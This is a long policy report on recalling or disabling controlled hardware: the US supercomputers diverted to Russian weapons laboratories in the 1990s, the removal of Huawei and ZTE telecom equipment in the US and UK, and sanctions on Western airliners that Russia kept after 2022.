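The United States learned of the Russian purchases on 13 January 1997, when Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, told reporters that the country's nuclear weapons laboratories had acquired American supercomputers. He said the machines were ten times more powerful than any the laboratories had used before and would help Russia check that its weapons were safe and reliable without test explosions. The Commerce Department had turned down two applications to sell such machines to Russian weapons laboratories three months earlier. Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, told Congress that the sales would probably have remained unknown if the minister had not boasted about them (*Selling US Supercomputers*, 1997).

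Four of the computers were Silicon Graphics servers at Chelyabinsk-70, a weapons laboratory in the Urals town of Snezhinsk. They had cost $650,000, according to *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond, 1997). The laboratory had said it would use them to model radioactive pollution in water. Silicon Graphics checked the government's list of banned parties, did not find the buyer, and shipped the servers in September 1996 without a licence.

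A Commerce spokesperson replied that exporters have to know their customers and that checking the list is not enough. Milhollin pointed out that Commerce's own 1995 guide to Russian defence companies listed the laboratory's product line as the "development of nuclear weapons". But he also blamed the department, which had refused to send computer companies a list of sensitive sites when the government's nuclear experts asked it to. In February 1997 Silicon Graphics (1997) said it had believed no licence was necessary, and admitted "errors in judgment" in failing to ask the right questions.

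The IBM computers went to Arzamas-16, the laboratory in the closed city of Sarov, but early reports disagreed on the number. Diamond listed a single system worth $7 million. That October, the Jamestown Foundation's *Expose About Russian Purchase of Advanced U.S. Computers* reported that the laboratory had 16 computers instead of one. Around the same time, Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Seek Compromise Over Disputed Computers* reported one 16-processor machine and another of a different type.

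*IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (USIS Washington File, 1998) reproduces the Justice Department's statement on IBM's guilty plea. The statement shows that IBM's Moscow subsidiary sold 16 separate RS/6000 computers, with two high-speed switches to join them into a network, for about $1.5 million. Some reports treated the 16 as one machine, presumably because networked computers can divide up a calculation and work on it together. The subsidiary also sold a seventeenth computer, a different RS/6000 model, for about $600,000.

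The subsidiary had been negotiating with the laboratory since early 1995 and knew that it worked on nuclear explosives. In February 1996, IBM applied for a licence to sell the laboratory another RS/6000, which would have shipped from Germany, but the German government refused permission in May. The subsidiary then dealt with Ofort, a Russian reseller, knowing that the machines were for Arzamas-16. *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998) reports that the subsidiary told IBM's headquarters they were for oil-field research.

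The 16 computers reached Sarov by truck from the Netherlands in October 1996, and an IBM employee helped to install them in November. The seventeenth left the Netherlands for Sarov in February 1997, about a month after Mikhailov told the world's press about the purchases. The laboratory had at least one other supplier besides IBM's subsidiary. *Fines Assessed for Illegal Transshipment of Computers to Russia* (2002) records a $40,000 penalty for a Texas company that sent the laboratory computers from Germany in 1996.

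The United States first insisted that Russia return the computers. An IBM spokesman said the company also tried to recall its machines, but the reseller refused to cooperate and IBM stopped doing business with it (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase*, 1997). This did not affect the computers already in Sarov. Russia's atomic energy ministry maintained that it had bought the equipment through the usual channels without breaking any US export controls.

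Russian officials also felt Washington owed them the technology. They said American negotiators had hinted that Russia would get access to US computers if it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions. The Clinton administration denied this, saying it had offered only scientific exchanges on unclassified subjects.

In the autumn of 1997, at an International Atomic Energy Agency meeting in Vienna, Mikhailov reportedly suggested to the US energy secretary, Federico Peña, that Russia could move the computers to non-military sites and run them under American monitoring. On 27 October, a State Department spokesman, James Rubin, said that the United States would accept a move to civilian use. He warned that if Russia refused to cooperate, it could face tighter export controls and would put joint work between the two countries at risk.

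Nine months later the computers were still in the laboratories. Arms Control Today's *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale* (1998) reported that Russia had refused to return the 16 IBM computers and claimed not to know where the seventeenth was. Vice President Al Gore had raised the issue without result. A Commerce Department official said the government was still trying to recover the machines, and a Russian embassy spokesman said Moscow was willing to discuss it.

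IBM's subsidiary pleaded guilty on 31 July 1998 and received the maximum penalties, an $8.5 million criminal fine and a $171,000 civil penalty. The $8.67 million total was about four times what the subsidiary had earned from the sales. The prosecution probably made other companies more careful, but the American court had no authority over the laboratory that was using the computers.

The two governments reached an agreement on the 16 computers in 1999. On 30 September, 32 months after Mikhailov's press conference, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson announced that they had gone from the weapons laboratory to a civilian "open computing center", as Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* reported. The computers stayed in Russia rather than being recalled. The centre, in Sarov, belonged to the Nuclear Cities Initiative, a joint programme to create civilian jobs for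 Russian weapons workers. By August 2000 it employed 100 Russians on projects such as oil and gas research, according to the US government's International Information Programs.

The computers also mattered less by then. Their combined speed was about 10,000 MTOPS, and in July 1999 President Clinton had announced limits that would let civilian buyers in Russia buy systems of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a licence. Once those limits took effect, the centre could have bought an equally fast system legally.

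No one seems to have announced what happened to the Silicon Graphics servers. Mikhailov's 1997 proposal included them, but the agreement Richardson announced covered only the IBM computers. A similar civilian centre opened in Snezhinsk in November 2000, and the Washington File's *Former "Nuclear City" Opens Non-Weapons Computer Center* (2000) describes its commercial projects. The servers could have gone there, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

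In January 2003, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that Silicon Graphics had pleaded guilty to two felony charges and agreed to pay a $1 million fine and a $182,000 civil penalty. The company also promised that for three years it would not repair or maintain computers for any military or nuclear user in Russia without the bureau's consent. This withdrawal of support began more than six years after the sale, when the servers were probably close to obsolete.

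### Why China agreed and Russia refused

Both governments said they had bought the computers legally, so an admitted violation does not explain why they acted differently. Neither gave much detail about its reasons, but the circumstances suggest several.

China had more to gain from cooperating in September 1997. Clinton and President Jiang Zemin were due to meet that autumn, and observers thought China wanted the United States to activate a dormant 1985 agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation. China published new controls on its own nuclear exports two days before Foley's announcement. Returning the server was consistent with this effort, and Foley called it a "positive indicator" for future dealings over technology transfer.

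China was also giving up very little, since the institute in Changsha had one Sun server and Chinese buyers had imported dozens of other high-performance computers since the start of 1996. The Russian laboratories had far fewer alternatives. A prosecutor in the IBM case said that any computer was valuable to Arzamas-16 because Russian computer technology was so far behind. A 1998 Energy Department study offers some evidence against this explanation, as it concluded that high-performance computers could do more for China's nuclear weapons programme than for Russia's, because Russia had much more testing experience. But the server in Changsha was not at a nuclear weapons laboratory, and Mikhailov had publicly linked the Russian computers to maintaining the country's arsenal.

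Mikhailov's announcement probably also made it harder for Russia to return the computers. He had presented the purchases as an achievement, and would have had to reverse them publicly and drop his complaint about the test-ban negotiations. China had made no such announcement about the Sun server, which Albright raised with Qian at a ministerial meeting.

The American threat to Russia was also weak. On 28 October 1997, the day after Rubin warned of tighter export controls, the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict computer exports further to Russia, China and many other countries, so Russia would face tighter controls even if it returned the machines. Russia had to do less under the 1999 agreement and gained more from it, since the computers stayed in Sarov and the new centre brought civilian jobs and foreign customers.

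The machine-tool case suggests that China's quick agreement in 1997 was not simply national habit. CATIC and Nanchang had spent months trying to keep the six tools, and China had not let American officials inspect them.

### The checks that Congress required

The diversions helped persuade Congress that sellers could not screen buyers on their own. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, passed in November 1997, required sellers to notify Commerce before each sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a "tier 3" country, a group that included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. The government had ten days to object. Commerce then had to carry out a post-shipment verification of every such computer. The department published its rules for this on 3 February 1998.

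The advance notice helped only if officials knew something about the buyer. According to a Defense Department study quoted in *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*, officials assumed a buyer was legitimate if they had no information about it, which was probably right in most cases but could not be verified.

The visits far outnumbered earlier ones. In the three previous calendar years, embassy staff had checked 20 computers worldwide, and special teams from Washington had made 19 more visits in 1997. China had not allowed any checks, although it reportedly agreed to them in June 1998. Britain, France and Germany did the checks themselves and passed on the results, rather than letting American officials do them.

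Even a successful visit showed only where the computer was. Officials from the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO in 1998 that it was easy to hide what a computer was doing. An expert could examine the machine's internal records, but GAO considered this costly and intrusive. Licence conditions could provide for short-notice visits or remote electronic monitoring, but Commerce said it did neither and that monitoring was ultimately the exporter's job.

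GAO returned to the subject in 2004 and looked at checks on all kinds of dual-use exports. It found that the checks covered only about 6 percent of licences for countries of concern. Officials had rated 82 percent of the 428 checks favorable, but they had made 104 of the visits to the importer's office instead of the user's site, and rated 57 of those favorable. Of 25 companies that GAO visited or spoke to, 9 said that American officials had not asked about or tried to verify the licence conditions.

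Many of the agents lacked the knowledge to do more. GAO surveyed 35 agents who had taken part in checks, and 26 replied. More than three-quarters of the respondents had received no training in electronics, telecommunications or four other fields that together accounted for 89 percent of the checks in countries of concern. About two-thirds said licence conditions on computers and machine tools were easy to check, although for computers this seems to conflict with what the laboratory officials had said in 1998.

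Access for checks varied by country, and the 1997 disputes were a poor guide to it. Russia had always let Commerce carry out its checks, although some government bodies wanted advance notice. China required the Americans to follow an agreed procedure and, according to Commerce officials, limited the number of checks each year. A government that accepts inspections may still refuse to return a machine, and China had agreed to return a machine while it still allowed no inspections.

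The checks also had few consequences. Between fiscal years 2000 and 2002, Commerce put 53 companies on an internal watch list after 81 unfavorable checks around the world. The list was not public, so an American seller would not know that a customer was on it, and a listed company could still get a licence. Commerce officials said none of their closed enforcement cases had started with a check.

Commerce replied that a visit could confirm that an item had reached its stated user and help officials decide on later applications, but was valid for only "one point in time". GAO answered that Commerce, in its own guidance, called the visits the first line of defence against illegal transfers after export. In June 2003, Commerce had begun requiring agents to carry a copy of the licence conditions and to train on the relevant equipment before each trip. By that December, two agents had received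 the training.

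## Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from telephone networks

Governments have authority over the telephone companies on their own territory, which American officials did not have over the Russian laboratory that held IBM's computers. Since 2020 the United States and Britain have used that authority to make companies remove Huawei equipment and, in the American case, ZTE equipment. This is probably the largest removal that regulators have ordered at home on security grounds. The work has been slow, and more than six years after the American law took effect, carriers had finished fewer than half of the projects that the government was paying for.

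Telephone network equipment is dual-use because armies and phone companies need much the same switches, radios and encryption, and export-control lists have a category for it. A single mobile phone mast may carry family calls, ambulance dispatches and traffic from a nearby military base. In the 1990s cases, officials worried about what a foreign buyer would do with American hardware, but with Huawei they worried about the maker, because a supplier that writes a network's software and services its equipment could in principle intercept traffic or shut down parts of the network.

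The IET's *Operators must stop installing Huawei 5G kit from next September* notes that Huawei has repeatedly denied being a security threat. Techdirt's *Surprise* (2022) points out that nobody has publicly proved the American accusation that Huawei spies for China's government. But neither the American nor the British law requires such proof, since officials only have to judge that the risk is serious enough.

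### The American programme

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 became law in March 2020. It required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, to publish a "Covered List" of equipment that poses an "unacceptable risk" to national security. The FCC can generally add equipment only after Congress or one of a few specified security bodies has found that it poses such a risk. In 2020 the FCC ordered carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment bought with money from the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone service in rural and other costly areas. Many rural carriers had chosen the Chinese equipment because it was cheap, according to PhoneArena's *Some U.S. telecom firms still have Huawei and ZTE gear*.

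The Act set up a programme to repay carriers for the work, and the U.S. Code's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* limits it to carriers with 10 million customers or fewer. Under the process described in the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), a carrier submits a cost estimate based on either an FCC price catalogue or its own documented figures. The FCC approves the costs it considers reasonable and allocates a sum. The carrier then has one year from its first payment to remove, replace and dispose of all the listed equipment that was in its network when it applied.

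During the work, the carrier submits invoices. Staff from the FCC and the accounting firm Ernst & Young compare them with the catalogue and ask for more evidence if something looks wrong. The carrier reports on its progress every 90 days and on its spending twice a year, and certifies at the end that it has finished. If it breaks the rules and fails to correct the violation, it has to repay everything it received.

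Congress appropriated $1.9 billion for removing the equipment in December 2020, before carriers had submitted their cost estimates. In February 2022 Techdirt reported that the expected cost had reached $5.6 billion. The FCC eventually approved $4.98 billion in costs, $3.08 billion more than Congress had provided. It gave priority to carriers with two million customers or fewer, but could offer them only about 40 percent of what they needed. Viaero Wireless, a rural carrier, told the FCC that it could not afford to finish the removal with that funding. The FCC gave some carriers more time.

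In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The FCC raised the smaller carriers' allocations to 100 percent of their approved estimates and began paying out the new money on 8 May 2025, which gave those carriers until 8 May 2026 to finish. The FCC gave the rest to Level 3 Communications, whose applications it had earlier refused for lack of funds. This covered just under 30 percent of Level 3's approved costs, and the company has until May 2027 to finish. The FCC has since repaid the loan with proceeds from an auction of radio frequencies that raised $3.572 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). The public still paid, because auction proceeds normally go to the Treasury.

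Smaller carriers had certified 53 of their 126 projects as complete by 15 June 2026, up from 13 six months earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The increase came about a year after carriers got full funding, which suggests that money had been the main obstacle, although the approaching deadline presumably also made carriers complete their paperwork faster.

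Most of the others got extensions. The FCC gave 26 companies more time in May and another four in June (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*), and had granted further extensions by late September. It refused two requests in March because the carriers had not shown that the delay was outside their control. About 35 percent of the 80 progress reports in the latest round mentioned trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17 percent in the previous report to Congress. About 15 percent mentioned labour shortages, 15 percent bad weather and 11 percent delays with permits or site access.

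The FCC also has to find out what happened to the old equipment. In May 2026 it proposed a $14,000 penalty for Stealth Communications Services, which had refused to let inspectors into two of its premises. A provider in Utah admitted that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its foreign equipment and agreed to pay $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. These sums are small in a programme worth billions, but the threat of having to repay all the money is much more serious. The cases show that a regulator can lose track of hardware in its own country, even when it is paying the holder to get rid of it.

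### The cost of one project

The approved $4.98 billion averages about $39.5 million for each of the 126 projects. This is probably somewhat too high, because the total may include Level 3's applications, which are not among the 126. At that average, a carrier with 100,000 customers would spend $395 per customer. Few small companies could pay that to replace working equipment without raising prices or borrowing heavily.

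The programme also requires considerable administration, having received 57,743 claims by 29 May 2026, or roughly 460 per project. The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30 percent of the projects' approved cost, while carriers had finished about 42 percent of the projects. The completed projects may have been smaller than average or cheaper than expected, or some carriers may have been slow to submit invoices.

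### The British direction

In January 2020 the British government decided to allow Huawei a limited role in the country's 5G mobile networks. It changed its mind in July, after new American sanctions restricted the company's access to US chip technology and British security officials concluded that they could no longer be confident in Huawei's future equipment. BT, Vodafone and Three had launched 5G with some Huawei equipment. Ministers said operators would have to stop buying the company's 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and remove what they had by the end of 2027.

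The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave UK ministers the power to designate a supplier and direct operators to restrict or remove its equipment, but only if they consider the direction necessary for national security and its requirements proportionate to their purpose. Operators that disobey could face fines of up to 10 percent of turnover or £100,000 a day, according to The Fonecast's *UK bans Huawei from 5G networks after 2027* (2020).

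According to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022), the government used the power in October 2022, when it sent a direction to 35 operators. The direction immediately banned new Huawei installations in 5G networks. Operators had to remove the company's equipment from sites important to national security by 28 January 2023 and from the network core, the central systems that route calls and data, by 31 December 2023. The government had extended the core deadline from January after operators complained about delays from the pandemic and supply shortages.

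During 2023 operators also had to reduce Huawei's share of their 5G and full-fibre access networks, which connect customers to the core, to no more than 35 percent. They must remove all remaining Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, but the direction does not require them to remove it entirely from their full-fibre networks.

The government expected the 5G removal to cost £2 billion, according to The Verge's *UK bans Huawei from 5G networks, with total removal by 2027*. BT put its own share at about £500 million. Britain did not set up a fund like the American one, so the operators had to pay for the removal themselves or pass the cost on to customers. The minister responsible, Oliver Dowden, told Parliament that the decision would delay 5G by up to two years, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*.

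It is hard to tell how far the British operators have got. The communications regulator, Ofcom, collects progress data and reports to the minister. But when somebody asked which of the four largest mobile companies had met each deadline, Ofcom replied in April 2026 that it did not hold that information and that the government department would (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). It added that national-security exceptions might apply to future requests.

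In *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*, Tarre (2026) reported in January that replacing Huawei equipment had taken longer than the industry expected. A connectivity specialist quoted in the article linked the work to London's weaker 5G performance. This is one analyst's explanation, and it does not show whether operators will miss the 2027 deadline.

### What the time and money bought

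British operators mainly asked for time. Telecoms Tech News reported that in 2020 BT's chief executive, Philip Jansen, said the company would ideally want seven years to remove Huawei from 5G and "could probably do it in five". He thought removing it from all British telecoms infrastructure would take at least ten years. The government gave operators nearly seven and a half years for 5G and did not order complete removal from the fixed network, so BT got roughly what it wanted.

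The long deadline let operators replace equipment mast by mast while keeping customers connected, and combine some of the work with upgrades they would have made anyway. Most Galaxy Note 7 owners returned their phones for a refund within months, but they did not have to keep a network running meanwhile. The British government accepted that the delay would leave equipment it distrusted in use for years, but reduced the risk by setting earlier deadlines for the core and the most sensitive sites. Some lawmakers worried that operators would stockpile Huawei equipment before the purchase ban and install it later, so the government announced that installation would have to stop at the end of September 2021.

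American carriers needed money more urgently, because many were small and replacing the equipment could cost more than they could raise. Reimbursement let them remove it without shutting down rural service. It also gave the FCC regular reports, invoices and a right to inspect, which is much more than US officials had when they were looking for computers in China. But Congress provided less than half the money at first, and carriers could not complete the work by rebuilding only 40 percent of a network. Congress could probably have saved two or three years by voting the full sum in 2022.

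### Equipment the FCC had already authorised

The reimbursement programme covers carriers' networks, but many other listed devices, such as security cameras and home routers, belong to businesses and households. Most electronic devices need an FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. In November 2022 the FCC stopped authorising new equipment on the Covered List, but it did not revoke earlier authorisations, so shops could keep selling older models.

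On 28 October 2025 the FCC adopted a procedure for restricting those older models too. Its *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2025) describes this as limiting an authorisation without revoking it. FCC staff publish a notice that identifies the equipment and gives their reasons, then allow at least 30 days for comments. They must consider the economic effects but give particular weight to the finding that the equipment is a security risk. They can then ban further imports and marketing, which includes selling, leasing, advertising and distributing. People who already own the devices can keep using them.

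Industry groups opposed any wider revocation that would require owners to replace equipment. They argued that it would be expensive, that regulators would struggle to identify all the affected devices and that somebody would have to reimburse the owners. Two American policy institutes, the Heritage Foundation and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, wanted the FCC to go further. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies pointed out that older devices can still receive software updates and send data back to their manufacturers.

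The FCC cited this argument as a reason to stop further sales, although it applies equally to cameras already installed. The FCC maintains that it can revoke old authorisations completely, and it kept its existing procedure for doing so. It chose the narrower measure of stopping further sales because it wanted to avoid disrupting users. It considered waiting for old equipment to wear out insufficient because sellers were still offering models that were years old.

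The FCC's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026), issued on 26 June, was the first use of the new procedure. It applies to previously authorised equipment that was added to the Covered List in 2024 or earlier, including products from Huawei and ZTE. For the Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the radio maker Hytera, the ban covers only sales for certain purposes, such as public safety and the security of government buildings. The FCC suspended the part about guarding critical infrastructure because a court had rejected its definition of "critical infrastructure" as too broad.

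Several small dealers said the ban would hurt them. One had $28,000 of Hikvision inventory and got all its revenue from the brand, and another had $500,000 of inventory. The FCC replied that lost sales did not outweigh national security and that other suppliers were available. It also refused to phase the ban in, because importers could have used the extra time to bring large amounts of the equipment to market.

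Hytera asked the FCC either to exempt spare parts and replacements from its ban or to reimburse users for new equipment. The FCC refused both, saying that continued imports of replacements would defeat the purpose of the ban. The FCC did not order anyone to stop using a device, but its refusal made some devices harder to keep in service. The effect resembles a withdrawal of support and costs the government almost nothing, because owners pay to replace equipment when it fails.

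Hikvision is arguing in a federal appeals court that Congress never gave the FCC the power to take authorised equipment off the market by putting it on the Covered List (Dreid, 2026, *FCC Overstepping Authority In Device Denials, Hikvision Says*). The FCC answers that a 2021 law barred it from revoking old authorisations in one set of rules but expressly left it free to do so in later ones.

### Drones, routers and modules

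The Covered List began with particular suppliers but now also includes whole categories of foreign-made technology (Badgi, *The FCC Covered List*, 2026). In December 2025 the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components, which blocked new models, although it later exempted some that were not from China. In July 2026 it proposed import and sales bans for certain drones it had already authorised, including "military-grade" models that can fly in swarms. The swarming-drone proposal would not affect drones people had already bought, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026). DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker, had already sued over the December decision.

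The FCC added foreign-made consumer routers to its Covered List in March 2026. The ban again applied only to new models, so households could keep the routers they had. But FCC rules also forbid modifications to listed equipment, including software updates. Without a waiver, millions of routers in people's homes would have stopped receiving security fixes and become easier to attack. According to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Consumer-Grade Routers Made Outside the United States*, the FCC waived the rule until 1 March 2027 for routers it had authorised before the ban.

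Modules are harder for a buyer to spot. A modular transmitter is a self-contained radio unit that a manufacturer can build into another product, so a device with a trusted brand name may contain a transmitter from a listed company. The October 2025 decision barred new authorisations for any device containing a listed modular transmitter, even if the FCC had already approved the transmitter. In July 2026 the FCC extended its restrictions to some other electronic components from listed companies, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*. The list's rapid growth has drawn attention in Congress, and in September the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Commerce Committee introduced a bill to give themselves more oversight of the list (Neenan, 2026, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*).

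### The EU's proposal and India's inventory

The European Union has so far left most decisions about Huawei to its member states. In 2020 they agreed on recommended measures for 5G security, but some governments did little to restrict Chinese suppliers. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would make removal compulsory. The EU would publish a list of high-risk suppliers, and mobile operators would then have 36 months to remove those suppliers' equipment from key parts of their networks. Deadlines for fixed and satellite networks would be set later. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree before the proposal becomes law.

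Huawei objected that the EU would be excluding suppliers based on their country of origin instead of technical evidence, and called this unfair and disproportionate. The three-year timetable may also be a problem. BT thought it could manage a five-year one, and operators in several countries would be competing for the same replacement equipment and engineers.

India is at an earlier stage. *India weighs rip-and-replace of legacy Chinese telecoms equipment* (Tomás, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the country's telecommunications department was asking operators how much Chinese equipment they had. If India gets this information before setting a budget, it may avoid the mistake Congress made in 2020.

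## Western-built aircraft in Russia after 2022

When Western governments cut Russia off from aircraft and parts in February 2022, Russian airlines were flying hundreds of Airbus and Boeing jets. They were renting more than 500 aircraft from foreign leasing companies, which recovered only a small share of them. The US government then tried to make the rest hard to use by threatening to penalize anyone who serviced them. More than four years later, Russia's largest airlines were still flying about four-fifths of their fleets.

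Withdrawing support ought to work well against airliners. They and their parts are export-controlled. Each aircraft has a serial number and broadcasts its identity in flight, so regulators can follow it on public tracking websites. Some engine parts must be replaced after a fixed number of flights, the navigation computer needs a new database every 28 days, and mechanics need approved parts and the manufacturer's current manuals. But when these supplies stop, the airline and its national regulator still decide when to ground the aircraft.

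### How the leases ended

On 26 February 2022, the European Union banned the supply of aircraft and parts to Russia, along with related insurance and maintenance. It gave leasing companies until 28 March to end existing contracts. Many of the largest leasing companies operate from Ireland, so the ban covered much of the leased fleet, which was worth roughly $10 billion. Airbus and Boeing stopped sending parts and technical support in early March.

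The lessors could repossess aircraft that were abroad. Aeroflot, the state-controlled national airline, stopped almost all its foreign flights on 8 March because of the risk of seizure. A government order banning the export of aircraft from Russia took effect on 10 March, by which time the lessors had had about two weeks to recover their aircraft. Russia's transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, said later that month that Russian airlines had lost 78 aircraft through repossession abroad. AerCap, the world's largest lessor, recovered 22 of its 135 aircraft and 3 of its 14 engines that were with Russian airlines.

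The country that registers an aircraft is normally responsible for certifying that it is fit to fly. Most of the rented aircraft were registered in Bermuda, and many others in Ireland. On 12 March 2022, Bermuda suspended the certificates of the Russian-operated aircraft on its register because it could no longer be confident that they were safe.

Two days later President Putin signed a law that let airlines put foreign-owned aircraft on the Russian register and get Russian certificates for them. The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, does not allow an aircraft to be validly registered in two countries at once. Savelyev said on 22 March that Russia had already moved almost 800 aircraft to its own register. The tail number of one Aeroflot Boeing 777, for example, changed from VQ-BFL to RA-73146. Within days, new certificates had replaced the old ones inside Russia, though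 Bermuda's decision still had effect abroad.

### The American list and the denial orders

The US controls on Russian aviation took effect on 24 February 2022. From 2 March, an American-built aircraft that a Russian company owned, controlled or leased needed a licence to fly to Russia. The same rule applied to a foreign-built aircraft if controlled American parts made up more than a quarter of its value. BIS's policy was to refuse these licences.

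On 18 March 2022, the U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a list of aircraft that had apparently violated U.S. export controls by flying to Russia from other countries. In *Commerce Department Identifies Commercial and Private Aircraft Exported to Russia*, officials warned that anyone in any country who refuelled, repaired or supplied parts for these aircraft could face prison, fines or loss of export privileges under General Prohibition Ten, which bans dealing with an item involved in a violation. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a legal analysis website, the list included nearly 100 aircraft, all Boeings except for one Gulfstream business jet. Most were apparently on lease.

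The list banned moving or servicing the aircraft, so a lessor needed American permission to collect one even after persuading the airline to return it. Several companies reported possible violations and asked for that permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let 12 aircraft return to owners in partner countries, seven of them from the airline Nordwind, and took them off the list on 30 March, according to its *Commerce Department Updates List Of Aircraft Exported To Russia* (2022). It added 73 others the same day. BIS had dealt with the requests in less than two weeks, which suggests that a service ban need not delay a recall for long if the regulator wants the hardware returned.

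By 2 August the list had grown to 183 aircraft. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Identifies First Foreign-Produced Commercial Aircraft Exported to Russia* (2022) added 25 foreign-built aircraft, all Airbuses. By then BIS had issued temporary denial orders against eight Russian airlines, including Aeroflot, S7, Utair and Azur Air, and against Belavia, the national airline of Belarus. The orders applied whether or not an aircraft was on the list, but they allowed BIS to authorise work directly related to the safety of flight.

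BIS has kept renewing its orders denying export privileges to Russian airlines. Kommersant's *США продлили экспортные ограничения для «Аэрофлота», Utair и Azur Air* (2026) reported another one-year extension for Aeroflot, Utair and Azur Air on 16 September 2026, and Kommersant's *Минторг США продлил на год отзыв экспортных привилегий у S7 Airlines* (2026) reported the same for S7 on 3 December.

### Which flights stopped

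Later flight records contradict the Commerce Department's statement in March 2022 that its list had "effectively grounded" international flights from Russia on the listed aircraft. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges; PJSC Aeroflot* (2025), which renewed the denial order against Aeroflot that September, cites records of 24 recent flights by four Boeings. Eighteen of the flights were international, mostly to or from Antalya in Turkey, Malé in the Maldives, Phuket in Thailand and Cairo. Two of the four aircraft had been on the original list, including the 777 that was once VQ-BFL. They had been flying abroad in breach of American rules for more than three years, presumably refuelling at foreign airports.

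BIS cited these flights as grounds for renewing the order. But the order had not stopped them, and BIS depended on other governments to do so. In a note that Bulgaria's aviation authority posted online, the U.S. government (2022) asked for cooperation over the listed aircraft and called its information urgent. Bulgaria and the rest of the EU had already closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, but Turkey, Thailand, Egypt and the Maldives had not.

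Russian airlines probably kept more aircraft at home for fear of repossession than for fear of BIS enforcement. For foreign routes, they preferred aircraft that no Western lessor could claim. In June 2022, for example, a Sri Lankan court ordered an Aeroflot Airbus A330 to stay in Colombo because of an Irish lessor's claim. Russia protested, and Aeroflot suspended its flights to Sri Lanka, which needed the tourists. The court lifted the order within days, and the aircraft returned to Russia.

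The United States had almost no way to enforce its export controls on flights within Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Aeroflot that domestic flights could break American law, but the airline, the airports and the fuel suppliers were all Russian companies with little American business left to lose.

The restrictions can still reduce an aircraft's value to a foreign buyer. *EuGH lässt Klage gegen Flugverbot für ehemals russische Flugzeuge zu*, in the German trade publication airliners.de, concerns Global 8 Airlines of Kyrgyzstan, which bought two formerly Russian aircraft that were still subject to the EU's flight ban. The EU's highest court has allowed the airline to challenge the ban, and a lower court must now reconsider the case.

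### How quickly the fleet deteriorated

In June 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant counted the aircraft at the country's 11 largest airlines, which carry more than 90 percent of its passengers. The airlines had 673 aircraft, and 130 of them (19.3 percent) were not flying, according to Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026). Experts considered about 10 percent normal, which implies that roughly 60 more aircraft than usual were out of service 52 months after the sanctions began.

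This count may understate the damage because it would not include aircraft that airlines have already removed from their fleets. Airlines also try to have as many aircraft as possible ready for summer, when demand is highest, so a winter count might well be worse. The total presumably includes the Aeroflot group's Russian-built Superjets too, which are weak evidence about Airbuses and Boeings.

The share of aircraft grounded varied widely between airlines. The Aeroflot group had grounded 37 of its 349 aircraft, while the other airlines had grounded 93 of 322. S7, the largest private airline, was not flying 33 of its 104. Pobeda, Aeroflot's low-cost subsidiary, was flying all 42 of its Boeing 737s. The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) attributes much of this variation to the age of the designs, since airlines with more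 of the newer Western models have had more trouble getting engines, parts and maintenance.

Most of S7's trouble comes from the Airbus A320neo and the longer A321neo. In 2023 the American engine maker Pratt & Whitney found that contaminated metal could cause cracks in some of these aircraft's engines, and called for them to be removed and inspected early. Airlines around the world had to ground aircraft while they waited for repairs, but Russian airlines could not send their engines to an authorised workshop. By November 2024 they had grounded 34 of their 66 A320neo-family aircraft, according to The Moscow Times' *Half of Russia’s Airbus A320neo Fleet Grounded Amid Engine Problems, Sanctions* (2024).

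The Russian airline S7 had grounded 31 of its 39 A320neo-family jets. Euromaidan Press' *Sanctions work* (2024) says that more than 20 of S7's aircraft were reportedly beyond recovery. The airline was saving its remaining engine life for busy seasons. A few other A320neos in Russia had engines from a different manufacturer and slightly fewer problems.

Sanctions did not cause all of these groundings, because the engine fault would have kept some of the aircraft on the ground anyway. S7 needed a specific repair on a new engine, and few workshops outside the manufacturer's network could do it. Pobeda's 737s are an older type with a very common engine, so used parts and independent mechanics are easier to find. Withdrawal of support therefore took effect much faster on the newer aircraft, even though they had most of their useful life ahead of them.

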